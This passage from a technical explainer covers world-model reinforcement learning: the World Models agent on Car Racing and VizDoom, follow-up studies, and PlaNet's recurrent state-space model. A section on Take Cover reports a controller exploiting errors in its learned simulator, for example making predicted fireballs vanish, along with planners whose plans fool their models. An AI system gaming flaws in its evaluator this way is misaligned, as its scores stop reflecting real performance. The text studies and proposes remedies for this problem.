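Each of the 32 entries has its own five weights $\pi$, five means $\mu$ and five standard deviations $\sigma$, which makes 480 outputs. The published parameter count fits this reading exactly, with 299,008 parameters in the LSTM and 123,360 in the output layer.

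The separate mixtures can each capture whether an event happens in their own entry, but the model draws the entries independently given the hidden state. If the fireball shows up in two entries, the draws will disagree 18% of the time, with a fireball in one entry and none in the other.

### The controller and CMA-ES

The controller multiplies the latent state and the hidden state by a matrix and adds an offset:

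$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

The game's three controls are steering, acceleration and braking. $W_c$ has 3 rows, one for each control, and $32 + 256 = 288$ columns, for a total of 864 weights. The three offsets in $b_c$ bring the total to 867 parameters. A tanh function then maps the outputs into the range each control allows.

At each step, the agent encodes the frame as $z_t$, chooses its action from $z_t$ and $h_t$, and only then updates the LSTM. When the controller acts, $h_t$ therefore contains nothing from the current frame; it is the state from which the network predicted that frame. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the hidden state gives the controller information about the future, but most of what it adds to $z_t$ must be information about the past. That can still help the agent anticipate, since the car's speed a moment ago strongly affects where it will be next.

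The controller trains with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. This method needs only the total score of an episode, so it doesn't have to work out which action earned which reward. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over complete sets of controller parameters, with a mean $m$, a covariance matrix $C$ and an overall step size $\sigma$, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 64 candidate controllers from the distribution.
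2. Let each one drive 16 random tracks and average its scores.
3. Move the mean towards the candidates with the highest averages.
4. Reshape the covariance matrix to favour the directions in which those candidates lay, and adjust the step size.

A simplified case with one parameter shows why the search widens and narrows automatically. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and larger values always produce better driving. The best quarter of the candidates average about 1.27, which becomes the new mean. CMA-ES measures their spread around the old mean, which gives 1.36, so the next generation searches more widely. If it measured the spread around the new mean, it would get 0.49, and the search would narrow while it was still making progress. If the best value is 0 instead, the best quarter lie within 0.32 of the mean and the spread drops to about 0.18. The full algorithm changes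 the mean and spread more gradually, and it takes longer steps when successive moves of the mean point the same way.

The controller has 867 parameters, so the covariance matrix in CMA-ES has 376,278 distinct entries, which is manageable. Ha and Schmidhuber chose CMA-ES because it works well for up to a few thousand parameters. It could not handle the millions in the VAE, which is the practical reason for keeping the controller so small.

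### The Car Racing experiment

CarRacing-v0 shows a car from above on a track that changes with every episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing* (Chang and Futagami, 2019) gives the scoring rule. A track has $N$ tiles, around 300. Each new tile the car passes over adds $1000/N$ points, and each frame subtracts 0.1 points. The episode ends when the car has covered all the tiles or after 1,000 frames, and an agent solves the task if it averages 900 points over 100 consecutive tracks.

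A car that is still missing one tile when the time runs out scores at most 897, so only a complete lap can score above 900. The threshold average of 900 therefore allows very few mistakes.

Ha and Schmidhuber tested three controllers on the same VAE. The first was linear and received only $z_t$. The second also received only $z_t$ but had a hidden layer of 40 units, giving it 1,443 parameters, more than the full agent's controller. The third was the full agent's controller. The table gives each controller's average score over 100 tracks and the standard deviation between tracks, along with the earlier results that Ha and Schmidhuber list.

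| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 343 ± 18 |
| A3C, continuous actions | 591 ± 45 |
| A3C, discrete actions | 652 ± 10 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | 838 ± 11 |
| VAE code only, linear controller | 632 ± 251 |
| VAE code only, hidden layer | 788 ± 141 |
| VAE code and recurrent state | 906 ± 21 |

DQN and A3C learn to act directly from rewards, without a model. Some of these earlier agents also needed image preprocessing, such as edge detection or frame stacking. The linear controller without memory wobbled and missed the sharper corners. If all its episodes ran for the full 1,000 frames, its score of 632 means it covered about 73% of the tiles. The same calculation gives about 89% for the version with a hidden layer.

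The full agent only just passed the threshold. Every 25 generations, Ha and Schmidhuber tested the best controller on 1,024 random tracks, and after 1,800 generations one averaged 900.46. The published 906 is the same controller's average on 100 tracks. With a standard deviation of 21, an average over 100 tracks should be accurate to about 2 points, so the gap of 5.5 suggests that the larger test included some bad drives that were absent from the smaller one by chance.

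This agent does not plan, and its controller does not train inside the model. While the car drives, the agent does not use the recurrent network's prediction layer, and the network passes only its hidden state to the controller. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a racing driver who reacts by instinct. The world model in this experiment serves as a feature extractor that turns a stream of images into 288 numbers, which a linear controller uses to drive.

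### 1.84 million episodes

The controller trained entirely in the real game. Its training took 1,843,200 episodes (1,800 generations of 64 candidates, with 16 episodes each), in addition to the 10,000 random episodes used to train the networks. At 50 frames per second, full-length episodes would add up to about fourteen months of continuous driving. Simulated episodes can run in parallel, but a physical car could not be trained this way.

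Ha found that the search reaches a score of about 880 within 150 to 200 generations, or roughly 200,000 episodes, so about nine tenths of the training went into raising the score from there to 900.

Even the smaller number is no saving over a search without a world model. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, kept Ha and Schmidhuber's architecture but dropped the reconstruction and prediction losses. They evolved all three parts together for reward alone, using a genetic algorithm that adds random noise to the weights of the best networks and keeps the variants that score well. In each generation, the algorithm tested 200 networks once and the best three another 20 times each. The best network scored 888 ± 66 after 1,000 generations and 903 ± 72 after 200 more with smaller mutations and longer tests. The whole search took about 320,000 episodes,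 many of them short because an episode stopped when the car reached no new tile for 20 steps.

Unsupervised training of the VAE and LSTM therefore left only 867 parameters to learn from reward, instead of over a million, but it did not reduce the amount of driving. The model would reduce the number of real episodes needed only if the controller trained inside it, as in the VizDoom experiment, or if a planner used it. SOLAR, by comparison, needed only about 1,500 episodes on its simpler driving task.

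### What the recurrent state adds

The jump from 788 to 906 could reflect what the LSTM learned from predicting, the 256 extra non-linear features it gives the controller, its memory, or some combination, because Ha and Schmidhuber's comparison changes all three at once. Later experiments on the same game separate these effects.

Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan left the LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the VAE and the controller. Risi and Stanley list the resulting score as 870 ± 120. The same code with a trained LSTM scored 860 ± 120, so training the LSTM to predict did not improve the score. A random LSTM still mixes past codes and actions into its state, which is enough to carry traces of the car's speed. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan used a smaller search than the original, and neither version reached 900, so training the LSTM might still give a small benefit at higher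 scores.

*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) gives reason to doubt that the game needs a memory. It describes a search for network layouts that work even when all connections share one weight. The resulting network received only a 16-number VAE code and had no recurrent connections. It scored 608 ± 161 with one tuned weight shared by all connections and 893 ± 74 with individually tuned weights. The average over 100 tracks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the second score is hard to distinguish from 900. That score is also about 100 points higher than that of the memoryless controller with a plain hidden layer in *World Models*, so the weakness of the memoryless controllers in that paper had a lot to do with their form.

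Chang and Futagami went furthest in removing training. They replaced the VAE with a convolutional network and the LSTM with a recurrent network called a reservoir, both with fixed random weights. They trained only a linear controller with 3,075 parameters, again with CMA-ES, over 500 generations of 16 candidates, with 8 episodes per candidate. This took 64,000 episodes, about 1/29 as many as Ha and Schmidhuber used. The table compares these results.

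| Agent | Visual code | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Trained VAE, 32 numbers | Trained LSTM | 906 ± 21 |
| Tallec and colleagues | Trained VAE, 32 numbers | Random LSTM | 870 ± 120 |
| Gaier and Ha | Trained VAE, 16 numbers | None | 893 ± 74 |
| Risi and Stanley | Evolved for reward, 32 numbers | Evolved for reward | 903 ± 72 |
| Chang and Futagami | Random, 512 numbers | None | 864 ± 79 |
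| Chang and Futagami | Random, 512 numbers | Random reservoir | 902 ± 21 |

Random weights do not always work. When Risi and Stanley evolved only the controller, on top of a random 32-number encoder and a random LSTM, the controller never learned to drive. A decoder they trained on codes from such an encoder could not reconstruct the track, so the codes had lost information that the controller needed. Chang and Futagami's 512 random features probably keep enough of that information. A small code needs training, whether for reconstruction or for reward.

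In Chang and Futagami's results, memory adds 38 points and cuts the spread between tracks from 79 to 21, which suggests that it mostly prevents the occasional bad drive. Each score in the table comes from a single selected agent, and the spread is across tracks rather than training runs, so repeating the search could change the order of the top four.

Car Racing is therefore a weak test of memory, which matters much more in other tasks. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), an agent races against other cars in Gran Turismo 7. Without its recurrent module, the agent could not overtake any opponent, and reducing the memory from 512 numbers to 128 noticeably hurt its performance.

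Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, studied a simulated air-hockey defender that temporarily loses track of the puck. They started with an agent trained with DreamerV3, a later world-model method. Erasing the agent's recurrent state at the moment tracking failed sharply reduced its saves. They then trained small networks to imitate the agent. A linear memory of 64 numbers matched both the original agent and a gated recurrent network, but it needed a non-linear encoder and output, and it learned from an agent that had already solved the task.

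### Prediction without a prediction loss

Tallec and colleagues' result leaves open whether a model can learn to predict without being trained to do so. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) tests this with observational dropout. At each step, the agent receives the real observation with probability $p$. Otherwise it receives the output of its own model, which takes the previous observation, real or generated, and the last action. The controller isn't told which it has received. Training adjusts the model and the controller together to increase the reward, and no term in the objective compares the model's output with the real observation.

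A simple calculation shows why this might work. Near the upright position, a pole on a heavy cart follows linear equations, and a controller that pushes in proportion to the pole's angle and angular velocity keeps it up if both gains are large enough. Many wrong models lead to such a controller. For example, a model that overestimates gravity by half leads to a controller that pushes harder than necessary but still keeps the pole up. Freeman and colleagues found that controllers designed for a randomly chosen linear model often balance the real pole too.

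In the harder task of swinging the pole up from below, the agent still succeeded when it received only a tenth of the observations. At 5% it succeeded about half the time. Freeman and colleagues then trained new controllers entirely inside the learned models and moved them to the real task. The best of these controllers swung the pole up but usually balanced it only briefly, because the model's balance point was slightly off vertical. The learned models did better than a model of the same size trained to predict observations, but the advantage disappeared when Freeman and colleagues made the predictive model ten times wider.

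The Car Racing experiment used the 16-number VAE code with its random noise removed. The model had one hidden layer of 10 units and predicted the change in the code, and the controller was about as small. After 1,000 generations of 64 candidates with 4 episodes each, the agent could still drive when it missed 70% of the frames. It scored around 800, a level that allows for occasional errors. The model's outputs, decoded into images, showed the car shifting on the road in response to steering, and sometimes an upcoming bend. After many steps without a real frame, they also showed a bend that did not exist. They tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

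Freeman and colleagues also froze the model and trained a 33-parameter linear controller on its 10 hidden units alone. Models that received about 40% of the frames gave the best results on average. With more frames, the agent had little need for its model, and with fewer, it saw too little of the track. The best single controller came close to the published scores of around 900.

In a third task, an agent on a grid collected apples and avoided fires. A typical model predicted the next view correctly when the agent moved down or right but not when it moved up or left. Accurate predictions in two directions were enough for the agent to find apples.

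These results support the claim that, in simple tasks, a model trained only for reward can learn to predict the parts of the future that the controller uses and leave out the rest. They do not show that training for reward is a better way to get a model, because a larger network with an ordinary prediction loss caught up. In Car Racing, the codes still came from a VAE trained on reconstruction. A model trained only for reward is also specific to its task, while Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE and LSTM were trained without reward in this experiment and could be used for another goal on the same tracks.

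The recurrent network has to predict better for planning than for supplying features to a controller. *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020) planned with Ha and Schmidhuber's combination of VAE and recurrent network, extended to predict rewards, and compared two versions of the network. When the network was trained on 10,000 random episodes, the same kind of data that had been enough for Ha and Schmidhuber's agent to score 906, the planner drove unsteadily and only sometimes managed sharp corners. It drove significantly better when the network was trained on 5,000 random episodes and 5,000 from Ha and Schmidhuber's finished agent. Random driving seldom produces a well-taken corner, so a network trained only on such driving has little basis for predicting what a well-taken corner leads to.

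## Training a controller inside the model, and how it exploits errors

In their second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller inside the recurrent network instead of in the game. The game, Take Cover, runs on VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

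### A game made of predictions

The agent has the same three parts as in Car Racing, but the latent state has 64 entries and the LSTM has 512 units. The LSTM also predicts the probability that the player dies in the next frame, so that simulated games can end. The VAE and the LSTM trained on 10,000 episodes of random play. A random player survives for about 210 steps, so the recordings add up to roughly 17 hours of play.

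In a simulated episode, the program draws each new latent state from the LSTM's predicted distribution and feeds it back in. It never generates an image, so neither the VAE nor the Doom engine has to run. The controller computes a weighted sum of 1,088 numbers, made up of the 64 latent entries, the LSTM's 512 outputs and the 512 entries of its cell vector, which holds its memory. It converts the sum to a number between $-1$ and 1, and the thirds of that range stand for left, stay and right. CMA-ES tunes the weights to maximize survival time in the model.

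The simulated episode ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than sampling death from that probability, since death is unlikely at any single step. The rule may also make the model easier to exploit. A controller that keeps the predicted risk at 40% per step for ten steps always survives them, but with sampling it would survive only 0.6% of the time.

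The controller in the main experiment averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, which it had never played during training. The best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

### Fireballs that vanish

In earlier attempts, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned two tricks that don't work in Doom itself. In some simulated episodes, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear.

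*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unintended solutions. It classifies the case as a flaw in the environment rather than the objective, because survival time was a fair measure of what the researchers wanted.

The controller's inputs made such tricks easier to find. In the model, the next frame depends only on the LSTM's internal state, the current latent state and the action. The controller receives both states in full and chooses the action. If some pattern in the LSTM's state makes a fireball likely, the search can find controller weights that respond to the pattern with an action that lowers that probability. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. In the real game, the controller still receives the LSTM's state, but the monsters' behavior does not depend on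 it.

### Why search finds the errors

Exploits like this can arise without anyone designing them, because selecting the best of many candidates favours those whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose that the 64 controllers in one CMA-ES generation are equally good in the real game, and that the model's estimate of each one's survival time is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100 steps. The estimate for a controller picked at random is correct on average, but the highest of the 64 estimates is about 230 steps too high. If the controllers' true survival times also vary with a standard deviation of 100 steps, the highest estimate is about 330 steps above average, and only half of that advantage is real.

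The controller tends to exploit the model's errors more as the search continues. As real improvements run out, the remaining differences between candidates come increasingly from the model's mistakes. The search also moves towards unusual behaviour, which the training data cover poorly. In Take Cover, few random episodes can have lasted close to 1,000 steps, so the training data contained little about what a player encounters after surviving that long.

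A planner that searches through action sequences faces the same problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it on DINO-WM, which predicts how the features of a pretrained image encoder will change. In the Wall task, an agent has to reach a goal in another room through a door. Tian and colleagues ran the CEM planner on 148 problems with 300 candidate sequences per iteration, and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

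| CEM iterations | Success rate of the plan |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. After 30 iterations, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier iteration's plan had solved. Tian and colleagues also compared pairs of candidates to measure how much of the difference in predicted cost appeared in the simulator. The average was 85% at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20.

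The failures came from an error in the recorded data. The agent in the images moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions, which the model also learned to predict, changed by only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. The original model's validation loss had looked normal.

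Failures this severe do not always occur. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

### The temperature setting

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulated game more random. A temperature $\tau$ changes the mixture of Gaussians from which the program draws each entry of the next latent state. In the usual form, which Ha had used earlier in a model of sketches, the weights and standard deviations become

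$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k' = \sigma_k\sqrt{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the distribution is the one the network learned. Higher values widen each Gaussian and make rare outcomes more likely. If the network gives a fireball a weight of 0.1, the probability of drawing one is about 13% at $\tau = 1.15$ and 16% at 1.30. At 0.50 the probability drops to 1.2%, and at 0.10 to about three in ten billion.

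Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. The table gives the average survival time in steps and the standard deviation between episodes. Each score in the real game is based on 100 episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
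| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a nearly perfect score, so the search doesn't favor controllers that dodge. In the actual game, the resulting controller did slightly worse than random movement, although the gap of 17 steps could be chance.

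With no extra noise, at a temperature of 1.00, the controller passed the threshold of 750 and scored about as well as the leaderboard entry, even though the model overstated its survival by about 280 steps. Raising the temperature to 1.15 added 224 steps in the game. That gain is about three standard errors, so the second controller was very probably better than the first. But the table appears to show only one controller per temperature, so it is unclear how much of the gain would survive retraining.

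Noise helps because a trick that depends on steering the LSTM into an exact state stops working when the next state varies. The controller also has to leave more room around fireballs whose paths it can't predict, which helps in the real game too. With too much noise, the player often dies whatever it does, and luck makes it hard to tell good controllers from bad ones. At a temperature of 1.30, the controller barely passed the threshold, though its results varied much less.

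The score in the model can't be used to choose the temperature, because it is highest at 0.10 and falls with each increase. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting from scores in the real game. Their agent learned its weights entirely inside the model, but this important setting came from 500 real episodes, 100 for each temperature. That is still far fewer than the 1.84 million episodes for the Car Racing controller.

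### Limits on any remedy

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. In Take Cover, for example, a controller that makes fireballs vanish might score higher in the model than one that dodges them, but lower in the game. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, such a reversal always exists unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

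The theorem does not specify how large the reversals are or whether a search will find them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model can avoid all but small reversals. Practical remedies aim to make exploitation rarer or less harmful, but each has a drawback.

Random latent states, which PlaNet's transition model also has, take little extra work to add to a model that already predicts a distribution. But raising the temperature adds noise everywhere, including where the model is accurate, and it does not correct consistent mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's model could not keep track of the number of monsters, and changing the temperature would not fix that.

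### Penalties for uncertain predictions

A more targeted approach subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions are doubtful:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for an action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, applied this to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded images. The standard way to estimate $u$ is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. An ensemble of image-prediction models takes a lot of memory and computation, so they shared one encoder and decoder and used several transition models in the latent space. Each training step updates only one randomly chosen transition model, so training takes about as much computation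 as it would for a single model.

If $u$ is large enough to cover the true error, the penalised return never exceeds the real one, so the agent cannot gain by fooling the model. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty that policy $\pi$ would encounter in the model. If some policy would earn 100 and incur a total penalty of 5, the learned policy earns at least 90.

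The penalty can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the model predicts returns correctly, and a new policy earns 100 with a penalty of 30, while a familiar one earns 75 with a penalty of 1. Their penalised returns are 70 and 74, so the agent chooses the worse policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports this trade-off for a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, using a model of the robot's state instead of images. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between the predicted and simulated returns but lowered the predicted task reward.

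The guarantee also depends on $u$, and disagreement between models can be a poor estimate of error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied recurrent state-space models, the type PlaNet introduced. Ensemble disagreement reflected the uncertainty of individual predictions, but not the error that accumulated over a long rollout. The rollouts drifted towards regions of the latent space with plenty of training data, where the models agreed, even as the predictions moved further from the real environment. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be small in some places where it is most needed.

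*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to computing uncertainty from the prediction itself, which can look confident in situations absent from the model's training data. The paper instead proposes learning an uncertainty value as part of the latent transition and accumulating it along the rollout.

In the Wall experiments, penalising disagreement among five predictors, four of which Tian and colleagues had to train, raised success from 39% to 61%. A different penalty raised it to 76%. This method uses a small network to estimate the sum of the actions between two consecutive predicted states from the states themselves, and penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. It added at most 3.1% to planning time, but it suits tasks in which actions simply add together. On Reacher, where the actions are torques, it raised success only from 37% to 41%.

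### Fresh data and replanning

The most direct remedy is to correct the model in the states the controller visits. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between real play and retraining, but they did not test this. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the effect in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The model predicts the full game state instead of images, so it has no encoder errors, but its policy trained only on simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps.

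Kieto's first attempts to keep training failed. The policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measure inside the model tracked the collapse, and the correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the model overvalued safe play.

The model's errors also depended on who was playing. It predicted the right number of tower falls in its original training data, but 1.79 times too many in the policy's own games. After Kieto retrained it continuously on the newest games, its predictions were within 16% of the real count. Training the policy with the same recipe in the retrained model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

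The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map and none from the other, where the opponent also loses when it plays against itself. Its training combined fresh data with a penalty for moving away from the best policy so far, similar to SOLAR's limit on policy change. The process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which policies to keep. Using this many games loses much of the saving expected from training inside a model, but tests in the real game are hard to avoid when scores inside the model are uninformative.

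Frequent replanning limits the damage from model errors without changing the model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this with JEPA-WM, which uses the same image encoder as DINO-WM. In PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, executing a single plan succeeded in 77.1% of 144 episodes. Replanning at each of the six decisions in an episode raised this to 91.0%, but the planner had to score 54,000 action sequences instead of 9,000. In PushT, the same sixfold increase in computation raised success only from 67.4% to 68.1%.

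The extra computation is not always necessary. In PointMaze, replanning with a much smaller search scored only 1,920 sequences per episode and still succeeded 89.6% of the time. In PushT, the small search with replanning succeeded only 36.1% of the time, far below the single large search. Replanning also can't help a controller that has already learned to exploit the model's errors. The Take Cover controller received a new frame at every step, but its weights were fixed, so in the game it would have kept any habit that worked only against simulated monsters.

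## Memory and randomness in the latent state: PlaNet

Ha and Schmidhuber made their simulated game more random by raising a temperature parameter after training. PlaNet has randomness in its transition model from the start, alongside a deterministic memory. Hafner and colleagues call this combination a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The first three generations of PlaNet's successors, the Dreamer agents, kept the RSSM, and the fourth replaced it.

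### A random state forgets, a deterministic one predicts a single future

The simplest random design is a plain state-space model. It samples the latent state $z_t$ from a Gaussian that a network computes from the previous state $z_{t-1}$ and action $a_{t-1}$. (The PlaNet paper writes $s_t$ for the latent state, while the Dreamer papers write $z_t$.) Everything the model carries from one step to the next passes through a random draw, so it has trouble retaining information.

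In PlaNet's cart-pole task, the cart can move out of view. Suppose one latent entry holds the cart's position and each transition adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps without a view of the cart, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The network could in principle learn to set the noise to zero for entries it needs to remember, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution. The KL term probably makes it harder to find. A gap of 0.1 between the predicted and encoded means adds 0.5 to the KL term if both standard deviations are 0.1, but 50 if they are 0.01, so training discourages low-noise entries until the predictions are very accurate.

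A deterministic recurrent network such as the GRU, by contrast, can keep a number unchanged for as long as necessary, but it predicts only one future for each action sequence. If a hidden ball may reappear on the left or the right, a network trained on squared error predicts a blend of the two.

A model that predicts a single future is also easier for a planner to exploit. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 whenever a latent entry comes within 0.01 of some value. With deterministic transitions, the planner can steer the entry to that value and collect the predicted 10. If the last transition adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same plan lands within that range only 8% of the time, so its average predicted reward is 0.8.

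### The recurrent state-space model

The RSSM splits the latent state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prediction without the image:}\quad & z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{encoder, with the image:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & x_t \sim p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
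\text{reward:}\quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

In PlaNet, $f$ is a GRU with 200 units and $z_t$ has 30 Gaussian entries, so the full latent state has 230 numbers. The GRU's memory holds what the model can work out from the past, such as a velocity or where the cart left the image, while the random part $z_t$ holds what the past does not determine.

PlaNet's layout resembles that of World Models, where an LSTM's hidden state also determines a distribution over the next code. But the VAE in World Models encodes each frame on its own, while PlaNet's encoder also receives $h_t$, so it can interpret an ambiguous frame in light of what came before. PlaNet also uses a single Gaussian for each entry instead of a mixture of five, and trains all the parts together.

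An earlier model, the VRNN, also combined a recurrent network with random latent variables. It feeds its generated observations back into the network, so it must generate an image at every predicted step. The RSSM feeds back only $z_t$, which lets PlaNet evaluate thousands of action sequences at each time step.

The image $x_t$ reaches the rest of the model only through the random draw of $z_t$, so the memory $h_t$ contains only the information about earlier images that passed through earlier draws. Hafner and colleagues impose this rule to prevent a shortcut. If the GRU received each image directly, the decoder could reconstruct the picture from $h_t$ and ignore $z_t$. The encoder's output and the prediction could then match perfectly even though $z_t$ contained no information, and the loss would be low. During planning, however, the GRU would lack the images on which the reconstructions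 depended, because future images are not available.

### One step with an image and one without

As the agent acts, it updates its estimate of the current state with each new image, which is called filtering. Suppose one latent entry tracks the cart's position. The GRU combines the previous memory, the previous draw and the last action into $h_t$, and the prediction network outputs a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for that entry. The new image shows the cart farther along. The encoder takes this image and $h_t$ and outputs a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent draws a value, say 2.45, and feeds it into the GRU at the next step with the action it chooses.

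If the cart is outside the camera's view, the image gives no information about its position. The encoder should then output the same distribution as the prediction network, and the estimate depends only on the memory.

During planning, PlaNet does not use the encoder after the current step. The GRU computes $h_{t+1}$ from the current state and a candidate action, PlaNet samples $z_{t+1}$ from the prediction network's distribution, and the reward network estimates the reward from both. The planner repeats this for 12 steps and scores each candidate action sequence on one sampled path.

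### The training bound

PlaNet trains on batches of 50 recorded sequences, each 50 steps long. It maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the images and rewards in a sequence, given the actions:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big] \Big)
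$$

The expectations are over samples from the encoder. The first term is the reconstruction term of a VAE, which here equals minus half the squared pixel error plus a constant. The second is the corresponding term for the reward. An image has 12,288 pixel values and a step has only one reward, so the image term usually dominates. An error of 0.05 in every pixel value lowers the first term by about 15, while an error of 0.5 in the reward lowers the second by 0.125.

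The KL term compares the encoder's distribution with the model's prediction from before the image arrived. In the cart example, the divergence is about 1.5. As in PCC's consistency term, the order of the two distributions suits noisy dynamics, so the model can learn how uncertain its predictions should be. Because the bound covers whole sequences, PlaNet avoids Banijamali and colleagues' objection to E2C's sum over pairs.

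The KL term trains the transition model by pulling its prediction towards the encoding. It also pulls the encoding towards the prediction, which limits how much new information the encoder takes from each image and can leave $z_t$ almost empty. Hafner and colleagues therefore allow 3 free nats per step, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. The loss counts any divergence below 3 as 3, so the encoder can always add that much information from an image without increasing the KL loss. Three nats are enough to narrow the possibilities about twentyfold. The drawback is that the prediction network gets no training signal from the KL term on steps where the divergence is already below 3.

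### Latent overshooting

The KL term trains the transition model only on one-step predictions, each starting from a state that the encoder has just corrected with an image. PlaNet's planner needs predictions 12 steps ahead without images. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also be perfect over many steps, but when capacity is limited, the model that best predicts one step ahead may not be the best over many steps.

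Suppose a sensor reading is the sum of a fixed offset and fresh noise, both with variance 1, and that the model may only multiply the last reading by a constant $a$. The best constant for predicting the next reading is 0.5, and it is the same for two or three steps ahead because the offset does not change. But a model that applies its one-step rule repeatedly multiplies by 0.25 after two steps and by 0.125 after three. Training on all three distances gives $a \approx 0.71$, which is worse for one step but much better for two and three.

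Latent overshooting extends this kind of training to the latent space. The program starts from a state that the encoder inferred at time $t-d$, lets the transition model run without images up to time $t$, and compares the last prediction with the encoder's distribution there. It does this for every distance $d$ up to a maximum $D$, so the KL term at each step becomes

$$
\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid x_{\le t})\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\big)\big]
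$$

where $z_{t-1}$ comes from a rollout that began at $t-d$, the weights $\beta_d$ set the importance of each distance, and the formula leaves out the actions. For distances above one, the gradients change only the predictions, so the encoder does not adapt to make long predictions easier. An existing method, observation overshooting, decodes every multi-step prediction into an image, which is usually too expensive. Latent overshooting generates no extra images. Hafner and colleagues show that each distance has its own valid bound, and conjecture that the combined objective is also a lower bound on the ordinary log-probability, on average over the data.

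The PlaNet paper lists latent overshooting among its three main contributions, but the technique slightly lowered the RSSM's performance in testing, and the final version of PlaNet does not use it. It did substantially improve the DRNN, which places a sequence of random states between two recurrent networks, and it also helped several models whose results the paper does not show. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Similarly, in the 2026 comparison of SALT and LeWM, training on five-step rollouts helped one model and hurt the other.

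### What happens without either part

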